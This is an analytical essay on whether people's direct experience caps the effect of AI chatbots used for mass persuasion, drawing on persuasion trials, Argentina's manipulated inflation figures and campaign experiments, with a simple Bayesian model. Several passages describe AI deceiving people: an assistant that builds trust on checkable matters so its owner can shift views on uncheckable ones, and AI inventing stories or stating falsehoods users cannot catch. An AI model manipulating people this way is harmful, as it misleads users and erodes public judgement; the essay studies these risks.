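# Does Direct Experience Limit AI-Driven Mass Persuasion?

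## The hypothesis and how it can be tested

Mass persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change the beliefs or attitudes of large populations. Governments, political parties, churches and advertisers have long practised it through speeches, print and broadcasting. Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems trained on huge quantities of text to generate text) can cheaply hold a separate conversation with each member of an audience of any size, which broadcasting could not. Researchers disagree about how much this will change what people believe. Some expect its effect to be limited, arguing that people check what others tell them against what they have lived through.

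Suppose one campaign tells shoppers that food prices have fallen, and another tells the same shoppers that a treaty between two distant countries is working well. If prices have in fact risen, the first campaign has to compete with what nearly everyone in its audience pays at the checkout every week. Almost none of them will ever see the treaty at work, so whatever they believe about it will depend on what other people tell them.

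Arturas Rozenas, a political scientist who studies authoritarian media, draws much the same contrast in Stats and Stories' *How autocrats use statistics*, a podcast interview about Russian state television. Someone in a provincial town may not know whether people protested in St Petersburg, but she knows that the grocery shop has raised its prices. Rozenas and his colleagues expected to find that Russia's Channel One hid bad economic news. They found practically no sign of this in 17 years of broadcasts, although the state media do suppress news of protests and corruption. He thinks the broadcasters hold back because viewers have their own information about the economy. He infers this from what the broadcasters did, which doesn't show what viewers believed, but it is an example of the idea from well before chatbots.

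The hypothesis is that as persuasion grows in volume and skill, its effect on beliefs levels off where direct experience contradicts the message. Direct experience means what a person has seen, felt, bought or lived through, and excludes reports, even good ones. A foreign radio station or an independent price index that contradicts the government is alternative information, meaning reports from sources the persuader does not control. A government can jam the station without changing what people pay in shops. The distinction is not always clear. Rozenas counts neighbours who cannot get jobs among the things people observe, which is right if a person sees the neighbour at home on a weekday but not if they hear about it from someone else.

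The levelling off is saturation, the point after which more or better messages produce almost no further change in belief. Slow growth is easily mistaken for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), estimated that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the leading models of the day would move opinion about 1.6 points further on a 100-point scale, and one with a hundred times the power about 3.2 points further, from a starting effect of 10.6. These gains are small for the computing power required, but they don't show saturation, because the second tenfold increase adds as much as the first.

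The hypothesis doesn't imply that people end up believing the truth. A shopper knows the prices in the two or three shops she uses. If food has become cheaper across the country but not in those shops, her experience will make it harder for an accurate message to persuade her that prices have fallen.

### Measuring a persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion between people who got a message and a comparable group who did not. Suppose researchers take 2,000 shoppers, pick half of them at random, and show that half a message claiming that food prices have fallen. Afterwards 43% of the people who saw it agree with the claim, against 40% of the others. The effect is three percentage points. (It is also a rise of 7.5 percent, since three is 7.5 percent of forty, which is why the two expressions should not stand in for each other.)

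In this literature, percentage points can also mean points on a rating scale, which causes confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and they report the difference between group averages in percentage points. A ten-point effect on this scale could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a fifth of them moved fifty points and the rest did not move at all, so it does not show that one person in ten changed sides.

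Other studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a message that moves the average by five points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it is hard to picture.

The same persuasive effect can look small or large depending on how it is measured. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly, in a single conversation, against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 of a point on the five-point answer scale. When the researchers treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500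 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot, the same conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. A small average movement can carry many people across the line between no and yes if they start close to it.

### Three limits that look alike from outside

Suppose a campaign moves average opinion by two points on a 100-point scale. It may have reached one person in five and moved each of them ten points. It may have reached everyone, but only one in five believed it and moved ten points. Or everyone may have believed it and moved ten points, then moved back eight over a month of shopping. A researcher who has only the final average cannot tell which of these happened.

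Researchers have long distinguished hearing a message from believing it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, describes earlier research as modelling opinion change in two steps, in which a person receives a political message and then accepts or rejects it. His own model adds a second flow of messages pushing the other way. The psychologist William McGuire used a chain of twelve steps, in which, as The Communication Initiative summarises it, success at each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. In the late steps, which are the most relevant here, a person who has accepted a message remembers it, acts on it and is rewarded for acting. A false message about everyday life is likely to fail at about that point.

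Reach is the limit when people are not exposed to the message. Exposure means whether, and how often, a persuasive message gets to a person. If reach is what keeps effects small, paying people to engage with the message should increase them sharply on any topic. Much of the 2026 debate over AI persuasion in the real world concerns this limit, since Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use moved attitudes only about a tenth as far as the one open conversation. Reach also varies by topic, which complicates the comparison between campaigns. Users of their chatbot were less likely to bring up the war in Iran than jobs and the economy, so on reach alone, the food-price campaign should do better than the treaty campaign.

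Acceptance is the limit when people hear the message but do not believe it. They may distrust the source or find the argument weak, or the message may conflict with their loyalties. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, adds that people resist arguments against their political leanings only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict. So effects should be small among committed and well-informed people, and larger when a source they trust makes the case. People can also reject a message without any direct experience of its subject. The treaty campaign can fail as badly as the one about food if the hearer's own party has denounced the treaty.

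The experience check is the resistance a message meets when it contradicts the hearer's direct experience. In the simplest case, people believe the message until events contradict it. The check can also work immediately, as when a shopper hears that prices have fallen while holding a receipt that shows they haven't. It then looks very much like a failure of acceptance. Of the three limits, only the experience check predicts that effects shrink on topics people experience directly but stay large on other topics.

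That prediction is hard to test because people tend to have older and firmer opinions about the things they live with, and firm opinions resist persuasion whatever their source. If a trial found a weaker effect for food prices than for the treaty, either direct experience or firmer prior opinions could explain the result. A better design would keep the message the same and vary the experience. Researchers could send the same claim about falling prices to towns where prices had fallen and towns where they had risen, or compare the household member who does the shopping with one who never does. If direct experience limits persuasion, the effect should be weaker in the towns where prices had risen, and weaker among the people who do the shopping there.

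A test also needs several levels of volume or skill, because the hypothesis is about what happens as persuasion grows. One weak advertisement's failure to convince anyone about food prices isn't evidence of a ceiling. The hypothesis would be supported if, as volume or skill increased, belief change levelled off on the matter people experience directly but kept rising on the distant one. If both levelled off at the same height, a general reluctance to believe would be the more likely cause. If neither did, the result would count against the hypothesis, at least over the range tested.

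### The arguments before the trials

Most of the best-known arguments on either side predate the large AI trials of 2025 and 2026. They are based on evolution, research on earlier media and guesses about where the technology was going.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, the leading sceptic about mass persuasion, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that virtually all attempts at it fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gives the evolutionary reason. Communication survives only where both the sender and the receiver gain from it on average. Had listening harmed our ancestors more than it helped them, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight. People can therefore safely be open to what others tell them only because they also check it, which Mercier calls open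 vigilance. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* he describes the result: people reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs, unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments.

This is an argument for the acceptance limit. It applies equally to a belief someone learned from a preacher and one she learned at the checkout, so on its own it does not predict a difference between the two campaigns. The "unless" also matters. Mercier tells 80,000 Hours that people dismiss much of what they see in the media partly because they cannot exchange arguments with whoever is trying to convince them, whereas among friends and colleagues they mostly change their minds when they should. A chatbot can exchange arguments, so by his account it has an advantage over posters and broadcasts, and a sceptic like him need not be surprised if it persuades people.

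Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied the sceptical view to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Their argument is mainly about reach. More misinformation does not mean that people will consume more of it, because attention is finite and existing misinformation already meets the demand. Most people would not see better misinformation, because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. To tip the balance, the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content. When messages are tailored to individuals, the main expense is getting them to people, and AI does little to reduce that cost. After the 2024 elections, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the outsized effects many had predicted had not happened.

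Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge two gaps in their 2023 argument. Most of the evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. They also mention in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, but they set this aside as entirely speculative.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, had seen the danger in that possibility in her late 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She agrees with the sceptics that political persuasion through short contact seems to do little (only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017), and she accepts the evolutionary argument for brief dealings with untrusted strangers. But she thinks the old methods were weak because personal attention is scarce. A husband or wife, who has years, probably has far more influence than a canvasser with a few minutes on the doorstep, and an AI companion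 or assistant could have years too.

One of Barnes's scenarios bears directly on the hypothesis. In it, an assistant is reliably right about daily matters, where its users know the truth. They reasonably come to trust it, and then rely on it for questions they can't check. Their experience lets them test its everyday claims, but the trust they gain from doing so lets the assistant's owner influence their views on the treaty. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her figures "very made-up numbers". She also warned that worries about persuasion and declining public judgement are the kind that people tend to exaggerate.

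In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside list reasons to expect AI to out-persuade people. It can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, it does not tire, and it can return to the same person as often as is useful. They also list reasons for doubt, including the persuader's own lack of experience, since a machine that has never tasted food is a poor reviewer of restaurants.

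Burtell and Woodside make two further points about the experience check itself. The first is that AI could quickly produce elaborate stories to explain away whatever does not fit, including inconsistencies in people's own lives. The shopper would still see the higher bill, but she would have a ready account of why it was an exception or somebody else's fault. If such stories work, the check is weaker than the hypothesis requires, even for food prices. The second is that a company loses customers when its system states obvious falsehoods, but not when it states ones that users are unlikely to catch. Burtell and Woodside offer no experiment for either claim, and the two are in tension, since the second holds only if people do catch lies about the things they can see. In that case experience would protect beliefs about prices, and persuaders would shift to subjects like the treaty.

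## How people weigh what they have seen against what they are told

A shopper whose bills have gone up hears the government announce that prices have barely moved. She can believe her bills, believe the government, or settle on an estimate in between, closer to whichever she thinks is more reliable. Bayesian models calculate how someone who handled probabilities consistently would combine such uncertain pieces of evidence. Real people may not reason this way, but a simple case shows what could limit persuasion and what could remove that limit.

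### Belief as a weighted average

Suppose the shopper's own experience suggests that prices rose 10% over the past year. She remembers last year's prices only roughly, so her estimate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, meaning she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 8% and 12%. The variance is the standard deviation squared, here 4, and the precision is one divided by the variance, here 0.25. When she gets a second estimate from a message, her new belief is the average of the two, each weighted by its precision.

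The government's messages put the rise at 2%. Any one of them may contain an error of its own, perhaps because an official quoted an unusual month. Call the typical size of this noise s. The messages may also all lean the same way, because they come from one government that wants prices to look stable. The shopper doesn't know how far they lean, and b measures her doubt about it. (In this simple version she thinks they are as likely to lean up as down.) If she averages n messages, the variance of the result is

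b² + s²/n

As n grows, s²/n shrinks towards zero because the noise differs from message to message and much of it cancels out, but b² stays the same because every message has the same lean.

If b = 4 and s = 4, a single message has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32, which makes it an eighth as precise as her experience. It gets a ninth of the total weight and moves her belief from 10% to about 9.1%. Endless repetition lowers the variance only to 16, so the messages together get a fifth of the weight and her belief settles at 8.4%. The first message accounts for more than half of the total drop.

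Someone who never does the shopping also starts from 10%, but his prior (his belief before the messages arrive) is a vague guess with a standard deviation of 8. One message lowers his estimate to 4.7%, and endless repetition lowers it to 3.6%.

| Messages heard | Shopper, one source | Non-shopper, one source | Shopper, sources she thinks unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
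| 100 | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| No limit | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

When all the messages come from a single source, belief levels off for both the shopper and the non-shopper. Doubt about the source causes this even in someone with no experience, so levelling off does not in itself show that experience is limiting the message's effect. Experience determines how far belief moves before it levels off, which is 1.6 points for the shopper and 6.4 for the non-shopper. The non-shopper also gets close to his ceiling sooner, covering five-sixths of the distance with the first message. In a trial comparing beliefs about food prices with beliefs about a distant treaty, the relevant measure is therefore how far belief has moved when each curve flattens.

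The last column of the table shows that experience does not set a firm limit on persuasion. If the shopper thinks that 100 messages come from 100 unconnected sources, she has no reason to expect them all to lean the same way, so in her estimate their biases cancel along with the noise. Her belief falls to about 2.6%, despite her receipts. Two such sources with one message each move her as far as a single source that repeats itself forever. The limit therefore depends on both her experience and how connected she thinks the sources are. If she thinks half of the variance in their biases comes from something they share, 100 sources lower her belief only to about 7.4%. This protection depends on her suspecting a connection, and a persuader can try to avoid raising that suspicion by faking a consensus.

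Unlike repetition, more skilful persuasion can raise the ceiling, but only by reducing b, which means getting the hearer to trust the source. Making the message clearer only removes noise that repetition would have removed anyway. If the shopper were sure that the government's figures were biased by no more than a point or so (b = 1), endless repetition would bring her to 3.6%, where the non-shopper ended up. Barnes's trusted assistant would start with a small b even on subjects its users can't check.

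The simple model holds the shopper's doubt fixed while she listens. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) uses a fuller version in which people also revise their estimate of the bias. On the figures above, the shopper who has heard the 2% claim endlessly concludes that prices rose 8.4% and that the government understates inflation by 6.4 points. The non-shopper concludes that it understates inflation by only 1.6 points, so he will correct the government's next figure by much less than she will. Experience may therefore do more to expose an unreliable source than to rebut any single claim, and her distrust could carry over to subjects she can't check.

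Experiments give some support to the averaging. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) gave people information from sources who differed in mechanical expertise, and in a second experiment asked people to rate how likeable someone was from adjectives supplied by acquaintances of longer or shorter standing. A more credible source had more influence, but less when the other source was credible too. This fits the model, in which weights are relative, but not a simpler rule in which each source adds a fixed amount.

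The assumption that doubt stays fixed is more questionable. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but came to accept it as they stopped associating it with its source. If forgetting halved the shopper's b from 4 to 2, the ceiling would shift from 8.4% to 6%. This pattern, called the sleeper effect, is easy to overstate. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish a true rise in persuasion from a relative one. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrows in both cases, but in the relative one it narrows because the trusted source's effect decays, while the distrusted source's effect starts low and stays fairly flat.

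### Argentina's false inflation figures

Argentina provided something close to a natural test of whether households would believe manipulated official figures. In February 2007 its government, facing a second year of inflation above 10%, fired the statistician in charge of the consumer price index. Official monthly inflation dropped from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. The manipulation continued until December 2015, and Cavallo and colleagues put the official annual rate an average of about 10 percentage points below unofficial estimates. A regular national survey shows that households' inflation expectations moved into line with the unofficial estimates instead of following the official figures down.

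This is a clear failure of state persuasion, but we can't attribute it entirely to direct experience, because Argentines had plenty of other information. Newspapers printed private estimates, and the firm PriceStats built an index from prices on retailers' websites, which *The Economist* adopted in place of the official one. In 2011 the government fined some private consultants 500,000 pesos each. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, then began publishing an average of the private estimates. A household that expected 25% inflation might have got that figure from its own shopping or from a newspaper.

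To see how people used the figures, Cavallo and colleagues ran a survey experiment in December 2012 with 3,138 adults. A control group got no information. Each of six other groups read that annual inflation was about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official indicator or an unofficial one. All six figures were real, because Argentina had many measures of inflation. Everyone then estimated inflation over the previous 12 months. The control group's average estimate was 28.3%.

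| Figure shown | Average estimate, official source | Average estimate, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People who read an official figure of 10% answered almost exactly like those who read an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% had much the same effect as an unofficial 30%. Readers seem to have added about 10 points to whatever the government reported, which was the right correction. Although an official figure of 20% was well below what the control group believed, it still made people think inflation was higher.

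Repeating the official figure of 10%, the government's actual claim about consumer prices, did not change the average. We would expect this if persuasion had already reached its ceiling, since the control group had heard the same claim for almost six years and one more repetition could add little. We would also expect it if people mentally converted 10% to 20% and found nothing new in it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

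The results don't fit the model neatly. A weighted average must lie between the values it combines, yet people who read an unofficial figure of 30% ended up at 34.8%, above both that figure and the control group's 28.3%. Perhaps they corrected the unofficial figures upwards too. The economist Ricardo Reis, in a comment published with the study, suggests that Argentines may have learned to distrust any inflation figure, whatever its source. Or perhaps people with low estimates raised them while people with high estimates kept theirs. Cavallo and colleagues did find that people reacted about twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation. They suspect that the manipulation caused this difference, since it gave people good reason to doubt reassuring figures, but they have no experiment from before 2007 for comparison.

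Reis also points out that people tend to drift towards any number an interviewer mentions, even a useless one. Cavallo and colleagues accept that this matters, having found in earlier work that only about half of the reaction in similar surveys reflected real learning. But the drift can't easily explain why the same number had different effects depending on its source. Reis also objects that people might have been scaling the official figures up proportionally instead of adding a constant 10 points. This is harder to answer, because the gap between the official and unofficial columns grows from about 2 points to over 7 as the figure rises, which a constant correction would not produce by itself.

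Two features of the design weaken the result a little further. Of the official figures of 20% and 30%, one measured prices across the whole economy and the other measured wage growth, so neither was a consumer price index. Stefan Nagel, another economist who commented on the study, notes that its interpretation depends on people not realising this. The sample also had too many educated people and too few government supporters. About 61% had finished higher education, compared with 16% of the population, and 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner, who had won 54% of the vote. Reweighting the sample to match the country gave similar results, but government supporters who join an online panel may differ from those who don't.

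Nagel contrasts this with Ecuador, where a software bug put an error into the official inflation statistics for several months. Carrillo and Emran (2012) found that the error substantially affected people's expectations. Ecuadorians bought groceries just as Argentines did, but they had no reason to suspect the statistics office, so in the model's terms their b was small. How far this counts against the experience check depends on the size of the error, since nobody would notice a one-point mistake in a weekly shop. But it suggests that shopping gives people less protection against a source they trust.

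Shoppers also differ in how firm their estimates of inflation are. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017), in *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices*, report from survey experiments that people in low-inflation settings have much weaker priors about inflation. Their explanation is that paying attention is not worth the effort when prices barely move. An Argentine negotiating a rent or a wage while inflation ran between 15% and 30% needed a good estimate, whereas people in a country with 2% inflation shop every week without forming one. They would then be less resistant to a false claim about prices, even though prices are just as much a part of their daily life.

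### Does trying something protect an opinion about it?

Market research offers a different kind of test, because companies can see who has tried a product and who has only heard about it. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, studied Yoplait 150, a newly introduced yogurt. Advertisements that work by telling people what the product is like should mainly affect people who have never bought it, since the others already know, while advertisements that work by making the brand glamorous should affect both groups. According to Adamopoulos's slide presentation of the paper, the data covered purchases and television advertising exposure for about 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988.

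The advertising mainly affected people who had not yet tried the yogurt. A later paper, *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (Ackerberg, 2003), fitted a model in which consumers learn from both advertising and their own purchases, and again found that the main effect of advertising was to inform. This agrees with the weighted average, because someone who has eaten a few pots already has a precise estimate of how much she likes the yogurt, and another commercial barely changes it.

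Ackerberg's result is weaker evidence about false messages. The yogurt commercials presumably did not contradict what buyers tasted, so the result shows that experienced buyers had little left to learn, not that they would have rejected a lie. The households also chose what to watch and buy, so those who tried a new yogurt early may have differed from those who didn't. A campaign telling regular buyers that the yogurt they enjoyed was bitter would test the hypothesis more directly, but yogurt companies have little reason to run one.

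By 1978, psychologists had found that attitudes people form through direct experience predict their behaviour better than attitudes they form second-hand. *On the predictive validity of attitudes* (Fazio and Zanna, 1978) examines whether confidence plays a part in this. *Attitude-Behavior Consistency* (Smith and Swinyard, 1983) found the same pattern with products. Attitudes formed by trying a product predicted purchases very well, and much better than attitudes formed from advertising.

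Confidence is fairly close to what the model calls precision, so these results make it plausible that experience makes people more resistant to persuasion. But they do not measure resistance, and an attitude that predicts a person's behavior well can still change in response to a strong argument.

Research that tested persuasive appeals on people with different amounts of experience addresses the question more directly, but its results are more mixed. In *Effects of Experience on Matched and Mismatched Arguments and Attitudes*, Millar (1992) cites a 1987 experiment by Wu and Shaffer on source credibility and prior experience as evidence that the type of attitude a person holds affects persuasion. He also cites a 1981 chapter by Fazio and Zanna for the idea that arguments can more easily overwhelm an attitude based on limited experience. His own experiment only partly supports this.

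Millar had 42 students try five types of puzzle and pay attention to how each one made them feel. Some solved one example of each type and the others solved five. Each student then read two messages arguing against their opinion of the puzzles, one about facts (such as whether the instructions were clear) and one about feelings (such as whether the puzzle built confidence). The factual message changed opinions more among students who had solved five examples than among those who had solved one. If experience simply made attitudes firmer, both messages would have changed the more experienced students' opinions less. The emotional message did change their opinions less, but the difference was too small to count as a finding.

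Millar's explanation is that the students had based their opinions on feelings, so factual arguments did not threaten those opinions and gave the students little reason to argue back. This makes sense for food prices too. The shopper's experience protects her belief about what she paid, but perhaps not much else. Her receipts would contradict a campaign that denied those prices, but she might be quite open to one claiming that the government had handled a worldwide shortage well, because nothing she had seen would contradict it.

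I would not put much weight on a result from 42 students solving puzzles. Solving five examples instead of one adds little experience compared with years of buying food, and the students' stated agreement with the messages did not follow the same pattern as their change in attitude. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that familiarity with a subject protects people from every argument about it.

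### When a person can check a claim

Economists classify products in a way that also works well for claims. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose qualities a buyer can inspect before paying (the colour of a coat), from experience goods, whose qualities she discovers by using them (the taste of a yogurt). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether the car needed it.

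Claims differ in the same way. "Eggs are cheaper this week" is a search claim, since anyone in the shop can check it on the spot. "The new bus line will cut your journey to work by ten minutes" is an experience claim, which a commuter can test once the buses are running. "The treaty has made war less likely" is a credence claim for almost everyone, because even if peace holds, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

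In the model, search claims and experience claims differ in when the hearer gets precise evidence. She has it from the start for a search claim, but she begins with only a vague prior for an experience claim, so repetition can shift her belief a long way before she gets evidence against it. Suppose the non-shopper, whose estimate of the price rise the government has lowered to 3.6%, takes over the household shopping and finds that prices have risen 10%, with the same standard deviation of 2 as the shopper. His estimate goes back up to about 8.5%. The persuasion was temporary, but he may have voted or signed a contract in the meantime. Similarly, a false claim about an experience good can persuade someone to buy it once, which may be enough for the seller.

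Experience never corrects belief in a credence claim, so the belief depends on the messages and on how much the hearer doubts their source. The hearer can do little beyond judging the source, and may judge it badly. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) argue in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who find it difficult to assess a message's arguments rely on rules of thumb and superficial cues, such as who is speaking. If so, b is based on weak evidence in the cases where it matters most, and a persuader can lower it by looking respectable.

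Most political claims belong to more than one class. "Food prices have fallen across the country" is an experience claim about the shops a shopper uses and a credence claim about all the others. If she hears that "prices rose because of foreign speculators", she can check the price rise but not the cause. A persuader can often avoid the experience check by conceding what people have seen and focusing on the rest. Similarly, an advertiser who can't persuade regular buyers that a yogurt tastes better can tell them that it is good for their bones.

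The boundaries also move when other people do the checking. A laboratory can test the yogurt, and a statistics office can average prices across thousands of shops. Most buyers get these results secondhand, so they can rely on them only as far as they trust the laboratory or the office. After Argentina's government took over its statistics office, citizens had to rely on the prices they saw while shopping and whatever private estimates they could find.

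### Firm beliefs can be wrong

The weights in the model are the ones a person actually uses, which may be wrong. People may rely too heavily on vivid personal experiences. They remember a loaf of bread that has doubled in price more easily than a bag of rice whose price hasn't changed since last year, and a few memories of price increases can feel like solid evidence about the whole economy.

Suppose the shopper's three shops are such a poor guide to national prices that her standard deviation should be 6, but she still uses 2. Suppose also that the government is telling the truth this time, and national prices have risen only 2%. With the right standard deviation, endless repetition of the government's figure would bring her estimate to about 4.5%. With the one she uses, her estimate stops at 8.4%, so her error is more than twice as large. To a researcher measuring persuasion effects, she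 would look just like someone who was seeing through propaganda.

Cavallo and colleagues tested how accurately shoppers remember prices. In 2013, when the Argentine government had frozen the prices of hundreds of products, their interviewers stood outside four supermarkets in Buenos Aires and scanned shoppers' receipts. They asked what each item cost now and what it had cost a year earlier, then compared the answers with prices from the supermarket's website. Prices had risen by an average of 1.9% for the controlled products and 21.7% for the rest, but the increases shoppers remembered did not differ detectably between the two groups.

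Shoppers were roughly right about what they had just paid, so their error was mostly about what they used to pay. Reis notes that fewer than 5% of the prices had risen by more than 60%, whereas shoppers' answers implied that over 40% had. He calls them "remarkably unsophisticated" on this evidence, but also concludes that Argentines had enough experience not to let their government dupe them. The two judgements are compatible because people who greatly overestimate price rises will reject a claim that prices are stable, whether it is true or false.

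The 2017 experiments also support the objection, though in a different way. Even with inflation statistics in front of them, people still gave considerable weight to their memories of supermarket prices. The researchers were asking about inflation in general, for which the statistics were the more accurate guide. Cavallo and colleagues attribute this reliance on memory partly to cognitive limitations. Someone who cares about her own budget does have reason to consult her memory, because a national index is no guide to what one family will spend.

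At the conference where Cavallo and colleagues presented their 2016 paper, the economist Justin Wolfers warned that the average belief can shift sensibly even if most individuals are badly wrong both before and after. He cited a survey in which 34% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought unemployment was higher than when Barack Obama took office, though it had fallen from 7.8% to 4.9%. Many of these people had jobs and neighbours with jobs, but that experience had not corrected them, perhaps because local experience is weak evidence about a national rate and leaves room for party loyalty to influence what people believe.

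During the price freeze, Argentina's government could truthfully say, at least for a while, that inflation had slowed. By the PriceStats index, annual inflation fell from 25.8% in January 2013 to 17.7% in May, and ministers advertised the controls widely. Households still expected about 30%. They may have sensibly judged that the freeze would not last, and Cavallo and colleagues think this probably played an important part. Nagel adds that people could have vaguely sensed that prices were more stable without being able to say which ones. But the shoppers outside the supermarkets, holding receipts for goods whose prices had barely risen in a year, remembered those prices rising as fast as all the others.

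## Why political campaigns change few votes

Election campaigns are among the most closely studied attempts at mass persuasion, and the usual finding is that they change few votes. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed a panel of 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May until the presidential election in November. Only about 8% switched from one side to the other. For roughly half, the campaign reinforced a choice they had already made. The people who followed it most closely had mostly made up their minds, and they mainly paid attention to their own side. In 1960 Joseph Klapper reviewed the research on mass media and concluded that mass media usually reinforce people's views and seldom convert them. Researchers use the term "minimal effects" for the finding that campaigns and mass media change few people's political choices.

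A panel survey can show which voters changed their minds, but without a comparison group that the campaign didn't reach, it can't show how many would have changed anyway. By the 2010s, most reviews of the field treated the idea that campaigns have minimal effects as refuted. Randomized experiments have since revived it, at least for American general elections.

### What the experiments found

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing studies, most of them field experiments (randomized studies in people's ordinary surroundings). In a typical one, a campaign sent leaflets to, phoned or visited randomly chosen voters and did not contact the others. The table gives the average effects in percentage points, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

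| Type of contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means that late contact persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 at the optimistic end. This estimate is less certain than it looks, because much of its precision must come from one large mail experiment, whose interval is almost as narrow as the combined one. The eight studies of phone calls and visits averaged minus 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. These increased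 the evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

Contact long before the election can persuade voters, but the effect fades. In one experiment, television advertisements initially moved the vote by 5.4 points, but the effect was gone by the later measurement. Kalla and Broockman also describe clear effects in primaries, though the confidence interval includes zero. The evidence for effects in ballot measure campaigns is stronger.

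Advertisements can fail because people look away, so several teams have tested them on people who had agreed to watch. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated an experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. Some people watched campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. Between 91% and 96% of those who saw a campaign advertisement remembered it, according to the study's *Errata*. On average, the advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large, so the true effect could be zero.

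Campaigns run such tests themselves and usually keep the results private. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed the complete archive of one testing company, Swayable, so failed advertisements were not left out. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races below presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These are again points on a scale, here of how likely respondents said they were to vote for someone, and conversations with AI have moved policy attitudes much further on scales of the same length. The 2018 average is the least reliable, because people who had not seen an advertisement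 were more likely to answer "no opinion", and the analysis excludes those answers.

The archive also shows how much skill matters. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was 1.5 points in 2018, 0.5 in the lower races of 2020 and 0.3 in the presidential race. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average would therefore have moved viewers 3.8 points instead of 2.3 in 2018, but only 1.1 instead of 0.8 in the presidential race. Better messages gained least where the average message was weakest, which is consistent with a limit on persuasion. But few voters had any direct experience of the candidates in either kind of race, so something other than direct experience could explain the pattern.

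### Newer evidence from social media

Two recent field experiments on social media had different results. In the first, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinion of Donald Trump, and the researchers could rule out an effect on opinion of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

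The results do less to rule out an effect on votes. The advertisements won an estimated two net votes per hundred Facebook users for the party whose advertisements those users mostly saw, with an interval from about zero to four. That could matter in a close election, and Allcott and colleagues say the advertisements may have been worth their low cost. The campaigns also made little effort to convert anyone. They showed most presidential advertisements to their own supporters, and 46% of those advertisements asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade.

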